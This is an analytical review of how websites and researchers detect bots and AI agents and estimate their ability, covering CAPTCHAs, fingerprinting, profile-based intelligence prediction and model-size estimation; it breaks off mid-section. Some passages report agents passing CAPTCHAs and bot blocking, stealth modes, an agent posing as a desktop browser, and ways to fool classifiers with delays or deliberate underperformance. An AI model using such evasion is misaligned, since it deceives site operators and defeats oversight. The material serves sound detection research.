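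A moderator can usually read an account's existing posts but can't question it. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Its participants tried to tell human group discussions from ones that language models had written in the style of social media, and identified the human discussion 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. The 61% is close to the 60% that *Who are you?* (2026) gives for players who chatted with bots for two minutes in a huge online game in 2023.

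### Judging by play

The BotPrize removed conversation from the Turing test. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes the first two competitions, held in 2008 and 2009 with the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In each round, a judge played a ten-minute match against a bot and a human, then rated both opponents on a five-point scale from "not very human-like bot" to human. All characters looked the same and had random names. The organisers also removed the hints that the game normally gives bots about good hiding places and weapons.

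To win, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human. In 2008 none convinced more than two, and the judges rated every human as more human than every bot. In 2009 each bot fooled one judge.

Some bots gave themselves away through weaknesses, such as getting stuck, forgetting about opponents and seeming not to plan. But very accurate shooting also gave bots away, so programmers made their bots worse on purpose. The 2009 winner, sqlitebot, delayed its reactions. The runner-up, ICE, deliberately aimed badly, taking into account the distance and how strong the opponent seemed. A higher rating could therefore mean that a programmer had improved a bot's planning or worsened its aim.

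One cue did depend on ability. For the 2009 contest, the organisers secretly changed what some weapons did. One now froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, which helped only players who noticed and switched to another weapon to kill the target. Humans adapted easily, and using the special weapons became one of the signs of a human player. Such a cue becomes less useful for identifying humans as bots get better at adapting.

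Hingston then made judging a part of the game. In the 2010 design, players get a gun with one firing mode for bots and another for humans. Choosing the right mode kills the opponent and earns the shooter ten points, while choosing the wrong one kills the shooter and loses them ten points. Players can use the gun only once on each opponent, so they have to study how that opponent plays before they shoot. The server records each shot as a judgment. Hingston proposed using this feedback to evolve bots that play like people, rather than bots that play well.

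### Puzzles for machines

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that a CAPTCHA is sometimes called a reverse Turing test because a machine takes the judge's place. CAPTCHA designers need tasks that people find easy and machines cannot do, and they have moved on from distorted text to images, audio and small games. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine learning can now solve many of the traditional kinds. Bot operators can also pay people to solve the puzzles, and a pass obtained that way is not evidence of the bot's abilities.

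Many newer systems do not rely on a hard task. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, analyses signals such as cursor movements, cookies and browsing history, often without showing the visitor a puzzle.

In early 2026 Fayolle and colleagues tested how well such defences work against AI agents. They built honeysites, websites made to attract and record automated visitors, and protected them with different defences. Then they sent in six AI agents and six simpler tools. The table shows some of the results.

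| Visitor | Type | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo puzzle | Cloudflare's bot blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | Fetches pages without a browser | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| Selenium | Script that controls a browser | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Skyvern with GPT-5.2 | AI agent | Blocked | Timed out | Passed |
| BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, stealth mode | AI agent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
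| Claude for Chrome with Claude Opus 4.5 | AI agent | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5 | AI agent | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The Prosopo puzzle comes closest to a test of ability. None of the simple tools solved it, and only three of the agents did: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. But the result depended on the harness as well as the model. In Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 found the right place to click but failed to click it. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to "a less capable model", but Opus 4.5 solved the same puzzle in OpenClaw, so the harness or chance is a better explanation. Sonnet 4.5 solved it in OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome but not in BrowserUse.

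The other two columns have even less to do with ability. Selenium only follows a script, yet it passed reCAPTCHA v3, which blocked Skyvern running on GPT-5.2. A plain cURL request got past Cloudflare's website protection, probably because it came from a university network with a good reputation. BrowserUse's stealth mode, which is supposed to hide automation, used data-centre addresses that Cloudflare and Google had already blacklisted.

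Another defence, Anubis, makes the visitor's browser do a calculation before letting it in. It blocked the tools without a browser and let in everything else, including the scripts.

OpenClaw with either Claude model, and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence, including two combinations of defences. Fayolle and colleagues tried only two CAPTCHA products, with default settings, so a harder puzzle might have stopped these agents. Developers have since released stronger models. In late 2026 the best agents will probably solve an ordinary CAPTCHA, but an agent that a site blocks isn't necessarily a weak one.

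### Scoring social media accounts

An observer cannot give an account a puzzle to solve, so detection software for social media works from the account's record. Botometer, a free service for checking Twitter accounts, gathered more than a thousand features of each account, covering its content, friends, network, sentiment, timing and profile details. It turned them into a score from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely bot). Programs like this are supervised classifiers, which learn from accounts already labelled as bot or human which features go with each label.

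Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, used Botometer to study how behaviour changes while a user is online. They collected 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. They split each user's tweets into sessions at every break of at least an hour, and compared sessions of 20 to 25 tweets. As a session went on, humans retweeted, replied and mentioned others more, and their own tweets got shorter, whereas bots showed no such trends.

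Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that over a session, people's performance declines while they are drawn further into interaction with others. An account whose behaviour stays constant is therefore more likely to be a bot, but this is not evidence of ability, just as the Rathbun account's regular hours were not.

The two researchers then trained new classifiers on tweets from a different set of accounts. Adding information about sessions raised the AUC of the best classifiers from 83% to 97%. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random bot's tweet a higher score than a random person's. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the test data included tweets from the training data. The added features also included a session identifier, which could have helped the classifiers recognise particular sessions instead of a general pattern.

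The labels are a deeper problem. In the election data, a "bot" was any account in the top 5% of Botometer scores, which meant a score of at least 0.53. "Humans" scored 0.4 or less, and the researchers left the 78,000 accounts in between unlabelled. This rule would have labelled about 19,000 accounts as bots regardless of how many bots there were. Human annotators labelled the accounts used to train Botometer. If they mistook the most convincing bots for people, Botometer would have learned to do the same, and a low score could belong to either a person or an unusually able bot.

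Pozzana and Ferrara set a high cut-off for bots because labelling a person as a bot usually does more harm than missing a bot, especially if a site suspends accounts on that basis. Even a detector that rarely makes this mistake can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, if bots are rare. Let p be the share of accounts that are bots, t the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged account really is a bot is

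t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bots and flags 5% of people. Among 10,000 accounts of which 10% are bots, it flags 950 bots and 450 people, so about 68% of its flags are right. If only 1% are bots, it flags 95 bots and 495 people, and only about 16% of its flags are right. For 95% of its flags to be right in the second case, it would have to flag only about one person in 2,000 while still catching 95% of the bots.

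The same arithmetic makes flags even less useful for finding capable agents. If one bot in ten runs on a strong model and the detector catches strong and weak bots equally often, fewer than ten of those 590 flagged accounts would be strong agents. Turing's game avoids this problem because interrogators know that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, whereas moderators don't know how many of their users are bots.

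### Fingerprinting agents in the browser

AI agents that browse the web are a newer problem for websites, because they use real browsers and do what people do. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded its visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements, along with technical details of their browsers. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, each made 1,000 visits, and on each visit they booked a flight, went shopping or replied in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks.

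All seven agents completed all three tasks, so Wang and colleagues could not have told them apart by success. They could do so by fingerprints, which are patterns of timing, actions or technical traces that mark a kind of client or model. They trained a classifier on the fingerprints and measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier catches everything and raises no false alarms. The classifier scored 0.82 using only technical details of the browser, 0.999 using only behaviour, and 1 using both.

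Mouse movement distinguished agents from people most clearly. People moved the pointer across the screen, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the thing it clicked. Typing differed from agent to agent. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Manus typed with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys. Skyvern entered all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and typed the rest. People typed far more slowly and less evenly than any agent.

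Most of these habits probably come from the harness. The source code of Browser Use, for instance, sets a fixed delay between keystrokes, so the typing would look the same even with a much better model. A difference that seems to show ability may also come from the harness. In the forum task, only Claude for Chrome switched from pasting to typing when the agents were instructed to. It may have followed instructions better than the agents that went on pasting, or their harnesses may have given them no way to type.

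Fingerprints also depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser's technical details raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier was trained to distinguish only these seven agents and would not identify an eighth as new.

The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's free bot controls blocked only Manus. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on these agents and the test left out Cloudflare's paid products. Cloudflare also lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably blocked Manus because Manus, unlike the other agents, identified itself.

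Fayolle and colleagues found that a website can identify agents without observing their behaviour. Their classifier told agents, scripts and people apart with 99% accuracy using the visitor's network address, browser details and the way its software set up an encrypted connection. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always had the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. Attempts to disguise agents often made them easier to identify. The stealth mode of Crawl4AI, another agent, changed the browser's description of itself in ways that did not match its other details. The human visits all came from two of the researchers' own computers, so accuracy would probably be lower with real users, whose machines vary more.

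OpenClaw got past every defence in the study, but it was among the agents that this classifier could identify. A site that collected the right details could easily recognise it.

Outside the laboratory, some bots pretend to be AI agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) includes a case from data collected by Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk, which needs no intelligence. Anyone who judged the visitors by the name they used would have credited them with that agent's abilities.

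The other case was the reverse. A real AI agent visited a telecom company's sites while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. A browser update exposed it. The company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the agent's traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of browsers.

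The update exposed the agent but did not show how capable it was. The list of things it had done on the site was better evidence of its ability, although its users may have helped with steps such as authentication. At another of Cequence's customers, 82% of the traffic behind 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. A capable agent can therefore be easy to detect because of how its operator runs it, while a crude password-guessing operation can go undetected.

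## Can a profile reveal how intelligent its owner is?

A person's profile can reveal their intelligence, though not very accurately. Researchers have given volunteers intelligence tests and tried to predict the scores from what the volunteers liked, posted or wrote. Unlike the bot detectors that websites use, these methods estimate ability, but researchers have validated them only on people.

### What Facebook Likes reveal about people

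Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who used the Facebook application myPersonality. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things they had liked, such as bands, films and brands. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not.

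Singular-value decomposition, a method for finding patterns in large tables, reduced the columns to 100 components. Each component is a weighted mix of Likes that tend to go together. A linear model then turned a person's values on the components, C₁ to C₁₀₀, into a prediction:

predicted intelligence = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

To test the predictions fairly, the researchers always fitted the weights on nine tenths of the people and predicted the scores of the rest. Only 1,350 of the volunteers had taken the intelligence test, Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, which asks people to complete visual patterns. Their predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.39.

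The best predictors of high intelligence included liking "Science", "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries". Liking "Harley Davidson" or the cosmetics chain Sephora predicted low intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence, but the model can predict intelligence from any like that correlates with it among the people in the training data.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction explains, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes. Here that share is 0.39², or about 15%. If scores follow a bell curve with the usual IQ average of 100 and standard deviation of 15, the 10% of users with the highest predictions would average about 110. That could be useful to an advertiser or to a researcher comparing large groups. But a single user predicted to score 110 could easily have an actual score anywhere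 from 83 to 137, a range almost as wide as the one for a stranger, 71 to 129. Given two random users, the model would correctly identify the more intelligent one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Hernández-Orallo's 2013 note, which drew on this study, suggested that employers might use such predictions in place of some applicant tests. At this accuracy, employers would often choose the wrong person.

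Later work on social media did no better. In *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, Settanni, Azucar and Marengo pooled the available studies and found an average correlation with intelligence of 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in intelligence. They had only three studies, and Kosinski was an author of two. In *How smart does your profile image look?*, Wei and Stillwell (2016) studied the profile pictures of 1,122 Facebook users who had taken an intelligence test. Strangers rated people who wore glasses or smiled as more intelligent, but neither was associated with higher test scores.

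### What writing reveals about people

Writing is much better evidence than Likes. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used essays by British children born in the same week of 1958. At age 11, they had each written about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". A language model from OpenAI converted each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and other software added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors. A combination of machine-learning methods then predicted each child's general cognitive ability, which tests had measured separately.

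The essays accounted for 57% of the differences in ability, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75. Teachers' assessments of the same children accounted for 62%, genetic data for 15%, and all three together for 70%. Nearly all of the essays' predictive power came from the language model's numbers, and essay length alone predicted far less. Wolfram also describes an earlier study in which 240,000 admission essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California accounted for up to 49% of the differences in their scores on the SAT, an admissions test.

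These predictions are informative about an individual child, although the child's actual score could still be nearly 20 IQ points above or below the prediction. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Every child was the same age and wrote on the same theme in the same year, so the differences between essays reflected the children more than the occasion. Forum posts share no common task. In *From Small Talk to Smart Talk*, Everett (2025) kept a common task by having a chatbot interview people, and trained software to infer cognitive ability from the answers of 457 employed adults. In 224 students, the inferred scores agreed acceptably with measured ability. However, an interview is a form of probing, and a moderator would need the account's cooperation to conduct one.

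### Why the same cues can fail for machines

Cues such as word length work for people because schooling, years of reading and similar influences shape both ability and writing. An agent's word length may instead be set by a line in a configuration file. Panfilova and Turdakov (2024) examined which features influenced models' predictions of intelligence for 1,358 users of VK, a Russian social network, in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. The model for verbal intelligence relied on the user's age and average word length. The model for logical thinking relied on the number of posts, and it gave higher predictions to users with more friends, likes and views. An agent has no age in the human sense, and its operator can decide how often it posts and buy it followers.

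Hernández-Orallo expected many good predictors to get worse once bots were among the users, and described several ways in which a profile could mislead.

A bot may assemble its behaviour from pieces of human behaviour. *Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher et al., 2020) describes four chat programs that were presented as using machine learning but only followed fixed rules to pick messages that people had written. If those people were intelligent, software that counts long words will give the bot a high score for their work. This objection applies less well to language models, which also learn from human text but can solve problems that no human text answers.

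Users may also misrepresent themselves, adding "Science" to their Likes to look clever or hiding their cleverness to seem more approachable. Kosinski and colleagues hoped that assessment from large samples of behaviour would be less prone to cheating than a questionnaire. That may have been true of volunteers who had collected their Likes before anyone knew which ones predicted intelligence. But a single instruction is enough to make a language model adopt a persona. An estimator trained on human writing would probably have scored GPT-4.5 differently with and without the slangy persona that helped it pass the Turing test.

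A bot's designer can go further and train it against the estimator. This would be easy with the linear model for Likes: the bot likes something at random and keeps the Like only if its predicted intelligence goes up. After a few thousand rounds, the profile would score very high, even though the program need not understand anything it liked. The same method can aim for a low score. A language model could also do the checking. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without special training, could infer personality from Facebook posts with an average correlation of 0.29. That study did not cover intelligence, but an agent could use a model to judge how clever a draft sounds before posting it. Hernández-Orallo expected the contest between estimators and bots to be endless, like the one over CAPTCHAs.

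Bots can also get help from people. A bot that receives a hard question on one forum might post it on another and return with the best answer. This help should count when estimating how well the account will answer the next question, provided the help will still be available, but not when estimating what the program could do alone.

The reverse case, people who use machines, has become ordinary. In 2013 the examples were calculators, search engines and translators. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a question about sets of numbers that had been open for 60 years. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the main idea came from the AI, and leading mathematicians then checked the result. Price's part is public knowledge, but if an anonymous account had posted only the proof, readers could not have told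 from it how to divide the credit between a person and a program.

### The missing reference agents

Despite these problems, some cues might still work for machines. Hernández-Orallo thought that free conversation would reveal more than Likes, and that strategies and alliances might reveal something about players in a game. Comments from other users could also help, as could a record of which subtasks an agent accepts or declines. To find out which of these cues work, researchers would have to compare the online records of many agents with their separately measured abilities, as Kosinski and colleagues did for people.

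Machine ability has become much easier to measure since 2013, for instance with the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues. Besides test scores for models, researchers need a collection of online records from agents whose model and harness are known. The browser study by Wang and colleagues used known agents, but its tasks were too easy to show which agents were more able.

Such a collection would also contain fewer independent cases than accounts, because a thousand accounts running the same model in the same harness are closer to one person observed a thousand times than to a thousand people. An estimator trained on them might learn to recognise a few models by their habits and look accurate until a new model came out. Hernández-Orallo recommended methods whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, partly because they could show why a predictor works only for humans. These methods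 would also make it easier to notice an estimator that had merely memorised its reference agents.

### Two attempts to judge the intelligence of bots

Researchers have tried to assess bots without such a reference set. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down after a day because of its obscene and inflammatory tweets (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*). *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot* (Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh, 2016) then used Tay's record to define a "bot intelligence score" meant for comparing bots in general.

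They analysed the tweets Tay sent and received. Their software sorted the tweets into categories, picked out names of people and places, grouped words into topics, counted how often words occurred and modelled which words Tay used in similar contexts. The score draws on these results. It is an observational estimate in the sense of the 2013 note, because nobody gave Tay a test.

But these analyses describe Tay's topics and vocabulary, and none depends on whether Tay got anything right. Tay picked up language from the people who wrote to it, so a rich vocabulary could have come from them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Tay could identify the Holocaust as a noun and associate other words with it, without knowing what people know about it as a historical event. A score based on vocabulary and topics would not distinguish those word associations from knowledge of the event.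 There is also no independent measure of Tay's ability to check the score against, such as the matrices test provided for Facebook users.

Assenmacher and colleagues studied what someone who wanted a social media bot could buy or download, rather than observing bots themselves. They first collected 1,102 items from ordinary and darknet markets, choosing the period before the 2017 German election. About a third of the items advertised particular capabilities, mostly liking, sharing and following. Only 21 items (2%) advertised anything intelligent, by which the researchers meant reasoning, planning and learning from context. Three of those 21 were on the darknet, and two of the three were tutorials on making chatbots.

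They then gathered the descriptions of 45,018 free bot projects that programmers published between 2008 and 2019. Only 134 (0.3%) mentioned AI or a related technique, and the researchers read those more closely.

| What the 134 projects contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Code for a specific purpose with little or no connection to social bots, such as distributing cat pictures | 42 |
| No code, or only fragments | 37 |
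| Chat programs | 32 |
| Tools for detecting bots | 23 |

Most of the chat programs generated text with the neural networks of the time and were often adapted from an online tutorial. Some had been trained on one person's writing, such as Donald Trump's tweets, and could imitate only that style. The researchers judged that none wrote convincingly like a human. One bot, billed as able to stand in for a human user, did little more than find and amplify interesting posts.

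Reading code avoids many of the problems with profiles, because anyone who reads the source of a program that only reposts messages can see that it does nothing else. But the study could not determine what any particular account could do, or how many accounts used each tool. It also missed private software. Assenmacher and colleagues thought that secret services might have reason to hide powerful tools, but that sellers and hobby programmers would not.

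The study did provide a reasonable starting assumption. In 2019, an observer could assume that an account writing original, sensible replies probably had a person behind it, since hardly any available bot could do that. Free agent software such as OpenClaw has since made that assumption useless, and the observer can no longer assume that a bot is simple either.

### Does good writing still show ability?

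Writing quality was informative in the British essays because the children differed so much in how well they wrote. Nearly all agents that run on language models write well. Suppose the scores an estimator derives from their writing have only a fifth of the standard deviation of the children's scores, and the relationship is otherwise the same. The essays explained 0.57 of the variance in the children's ability and left 0.43 unexplained. For the agents, the explained part would shrink to 0.57 × 0.2², or about 0.023. Their writing would then account for only 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.43), or 5%, of the variance in ability between them.

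Verbal ability is probably a poorer guide to other abilities in language models than in people. The children's essays predicted their mathematical and verbal ability at age 11 equally well, at 55% each, although the essays contained no mathematics. That works because children who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Language models have been much more uneven. In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, verbal, numerical and visual puzzles from IQ tests. In *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, Petrova (2026) reports on research of this kind and describes very high verbal scores alongside much weaker results on numerical and visual puzzles. Those models are now old, and the best current ones are excellent at mathematics. But an observer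 could not have detected the earlier weakness, or its disappearance, from the prose in a model's posts.

Clumsy writing is also weak evidence of low ability, because an operator can ask for it. The content of a post can still be informative. If an agent posts a correct proof of a previously unproved result, or finds a real fault in a program that its maintainers had missed, then whoever or whatever produced the post was able to do that. To use this evidence, a reader has to check the claim and judge how hard it was to arrive at, neither of which can be done by counting long words.

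## Can an observer tell which model runs an agent, and does that settle its ability?

Developers and independent testers publish test results for most well-known models. An observer could therefore estimate an agent's ability by identifying its model and looking up the results, instead of judging ability from the agent's posts or profile. This works only if the observer identifies the model correctly and the published results apply to that agent.

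### Recognising a model by how it browses

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can recognise an agent's model from its clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, assuming the visitor is already known to be an agent. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. All the models ran in Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model only screenshots of each page.

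A script in each page recorded the agent's actions, timed to the millisecond. The researchers calculated 41 features from each session, such as the average pause between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled and how widely its clicks were spread. They trained a classifier on some of the tasks and tested it on others.

They scored the classifier with F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it, and recall (R) is the share of that model's sessions that the classifier attributes to it:

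F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model has 75 sessions, and the classifier attributes 80 sessions to it, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 75%, recall is 80% and F1 is about 77%.

The study's headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets, compared with about 7% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit, as its average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, such as clicks or keystrokes, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

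Identification also becomes less accurate as the number of candidate models grows. On one Wikipedia set, average F1 fell from 97% with two possible models to 78% with 14, and a real website would have to consider many more.

Accuracy also depended on how closely the test resembled the training data. The last three rows of the table come from a smaller experiment with six models, in which the second harness was Browser Use.

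| Training data | Test data | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of tasks | Same set | 73–79% | 7% |
| One set of tasks | Other set on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| Both sets on a website | Either set on that website | 71–81% | 7% |
| One website | The other website | 26–30% | 7% |
| One harness | Same harness | 80–83% | 17% |
| One harness | The other harness | 10–21% | 17% |
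| Both harnesses | Either harness | 74–81% | 17% |

A classifier trained on a model in only one harness is therefore almost useless when that model runs in another. Training on both harnesses fixes this for those two, but an operator can write a new harness or change an existing one, and the observer would have no examples of it.

The operator's instructions also affect how well an observer can identify the model. In a test with four models, researchers told the agents to follow a fixed shopping procedure, which included searching once and checking results in order. The F1 score of a classifier trained on agents without those instructions fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining it on agents that followed the procedure raised the score to 96%, so the models still behaved differently from one another.

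Timing was the most useful feature for identifying the models, particularly how much their pauses varied and how long they took to start acting. Random delays of a few seconds made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining restored most of its accuracy because it could rely more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used. Retraining takes about three seconds, but the labelled sessions it requires are harder to get. A website cannot label an unknown operator's visits without already knowing which model made them.

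Some agents that visit a website will also run models it has no examples of. To simulate this, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and checked whether the classifier could flag that model's sessions as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for Twitter bots. Here it is the chance that the classifier rates a random session from the left-out model as less familiar than a random session from a known model. Guessing gives 0.5.

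Most models scored above 0.6, but a score near that level is too low to rely on for a single visit. GPT-5.4 did best, at 0.84 on one set. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets. On those sets, the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had trained on. An observer with an incomplete list of models may therefore name the wrong one with some confidence.

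### Recognising the framework

*Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100% accuracy in identifying which agent product or framework is visiting a website, rather than which model runs it. The researchers built a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as entering an email address or finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Six agents and three conventional web crawlers each visited it 30 times, and 30 people visited it once each.

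The classifier could use the timing of requests, details of the network connection and the visitor's behaviour on the page. Request timing alone identified 86% of visits correctly. Network details barely distinguished Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents from one another, because their connections looked almost the same. Behaviour on the page distinguished all six agents from one another and from people without error.

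The agents AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier never confused them, so it must have told them apart by their harnesses. Skyvern, for example, filled in text without pressing any keys. An observer who learns that a visitor uses Skyvern still doesn't know which model it is running.

The perfect score may not carry over to other websites either. Every agent got the same instructions for the same seven pages, and the classifier trained on 29 of an agent's visits before identifying the thirtieth. Some of the clues were specific to that site. For example, the features included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page on every visit. Lugoloobi and colleagues got much lower scores when they changed websites, which is a good reason to expect a drop here too. The 100% also excludes the crawlers, because they do not run the script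 that records behaviour, and the researchers did not test newer versions of the agents.

### Asking questions

An observer who can question an agent has more evidence to work with. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues that sends carefully chosen questions to an application and identifies the model behind it from the answers. It was right more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions. Like the browsing classifiers, it needs earlier data from a model to identify it.

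An unidentified model that repeats a known model's mistakes is probably related to it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models about very obscure facts and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, which suggests that they share most of their parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

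But such relationships can also exist between models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of the 21 questions they both got wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared unusually many mistakes with models from four other developers, possibly because Baidu had trained it on other models' output. Li cautions that many of these comparisons are based on few questions.

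### Estimating the size of an unknown model

If the observer cannot identify the model, its size (the number of parameters) might be the next most useful thing to know. Developers of the leading models rarely disclose this number. Li's main purpose was to estimate it from how many rare facts a model can state correctly.

The argument relies on earlier experiments, which suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, specifying the year takes about 9 bits. A model that knows a million unrelated founding years has therefore stored about 9 million bits, which takes at least 2.25 million parameters at 4 bits each. Better reasoning does not lower this minimum, because nobody can work out a founding year from general principles. Rare facts reveal the most about a model's size, since even small models know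 the common ones.

This gives only a lower bound, because a model with room to store a fact may still lack it if the fact wasn't in its training data.

Li compared models of known size to get from a lower bound to an estimate. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from common knowledge to questions that hardly any model answers correctly. The answer to many of the harder questions is the year an institution was founded, or a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer.

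A model's score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers, with nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores lie close to a straight line:

score ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variance in scores.

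For a model that scores 72%, the formula gives log₁₀(N) = (0.72 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3, so N is about 1,000 billion, or one trillion. Li's 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the real size is probably between 0.3 and 3 trillion. The interval can be this wide despite the high R² because the 93 models differ in size by a factor of more than ten thousand. Models of the same size can easily score 8 points above or below the line, and 8 points correspond to a factor of about three in size.

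When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. But the estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was about 490 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and the estimate for Llama 4 Scout was about 18 billion instead of 109 billion. The interval is probably too narrow for the largest models, because the data used to fit the line include only two sizes of at least a trillion parameters.

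The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two faults. The paper subtracted marks for wrong answers and stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which mostly helped small models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider reliable either.

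Li replied that an AI agent had done the work in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of undisclosed models. The current version no longer subtracts marks and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The three analyses fit the models of known size reasonably well, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.92, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of six. A good fit to models of known size therefore does not guarantee a good estimate for an undisclosed one.

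Refusals can also lower the estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 comes out at 236 billion parameters, far below the 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6. Li attributes the gap to the newer model's more frequent refusals and treats the 236 billion figure as a lower bound. Web search can inflate the estimate for an agent, because an agent that looks up a founding year rather than recalling it would seem to have an enormous model.

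*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size using famous texts instead of rare facts. Differences in training data matter less here because nearly every large model's training data includes *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible many times over. The method gives a model fragments of 37 such texts, each 4 to 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and checks whether it predicts the next word. Larger models memorize more of the wording. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then combines the 444 resulting measurements into a single number that tracks size.

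The fit is even better than Li's, with an R² of 0.95 on 19 models. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. But these were all dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time, and for these the method gives only a lower bound. The bound was correct for all 16 mixtures of known size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true figure, so an observer can't tell from the bound alone how much larger a model is.

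The next table compares the two methods on four models of undisclosed size. The third column is the size estimated from Nikolić's curve, assuming the model is dense.

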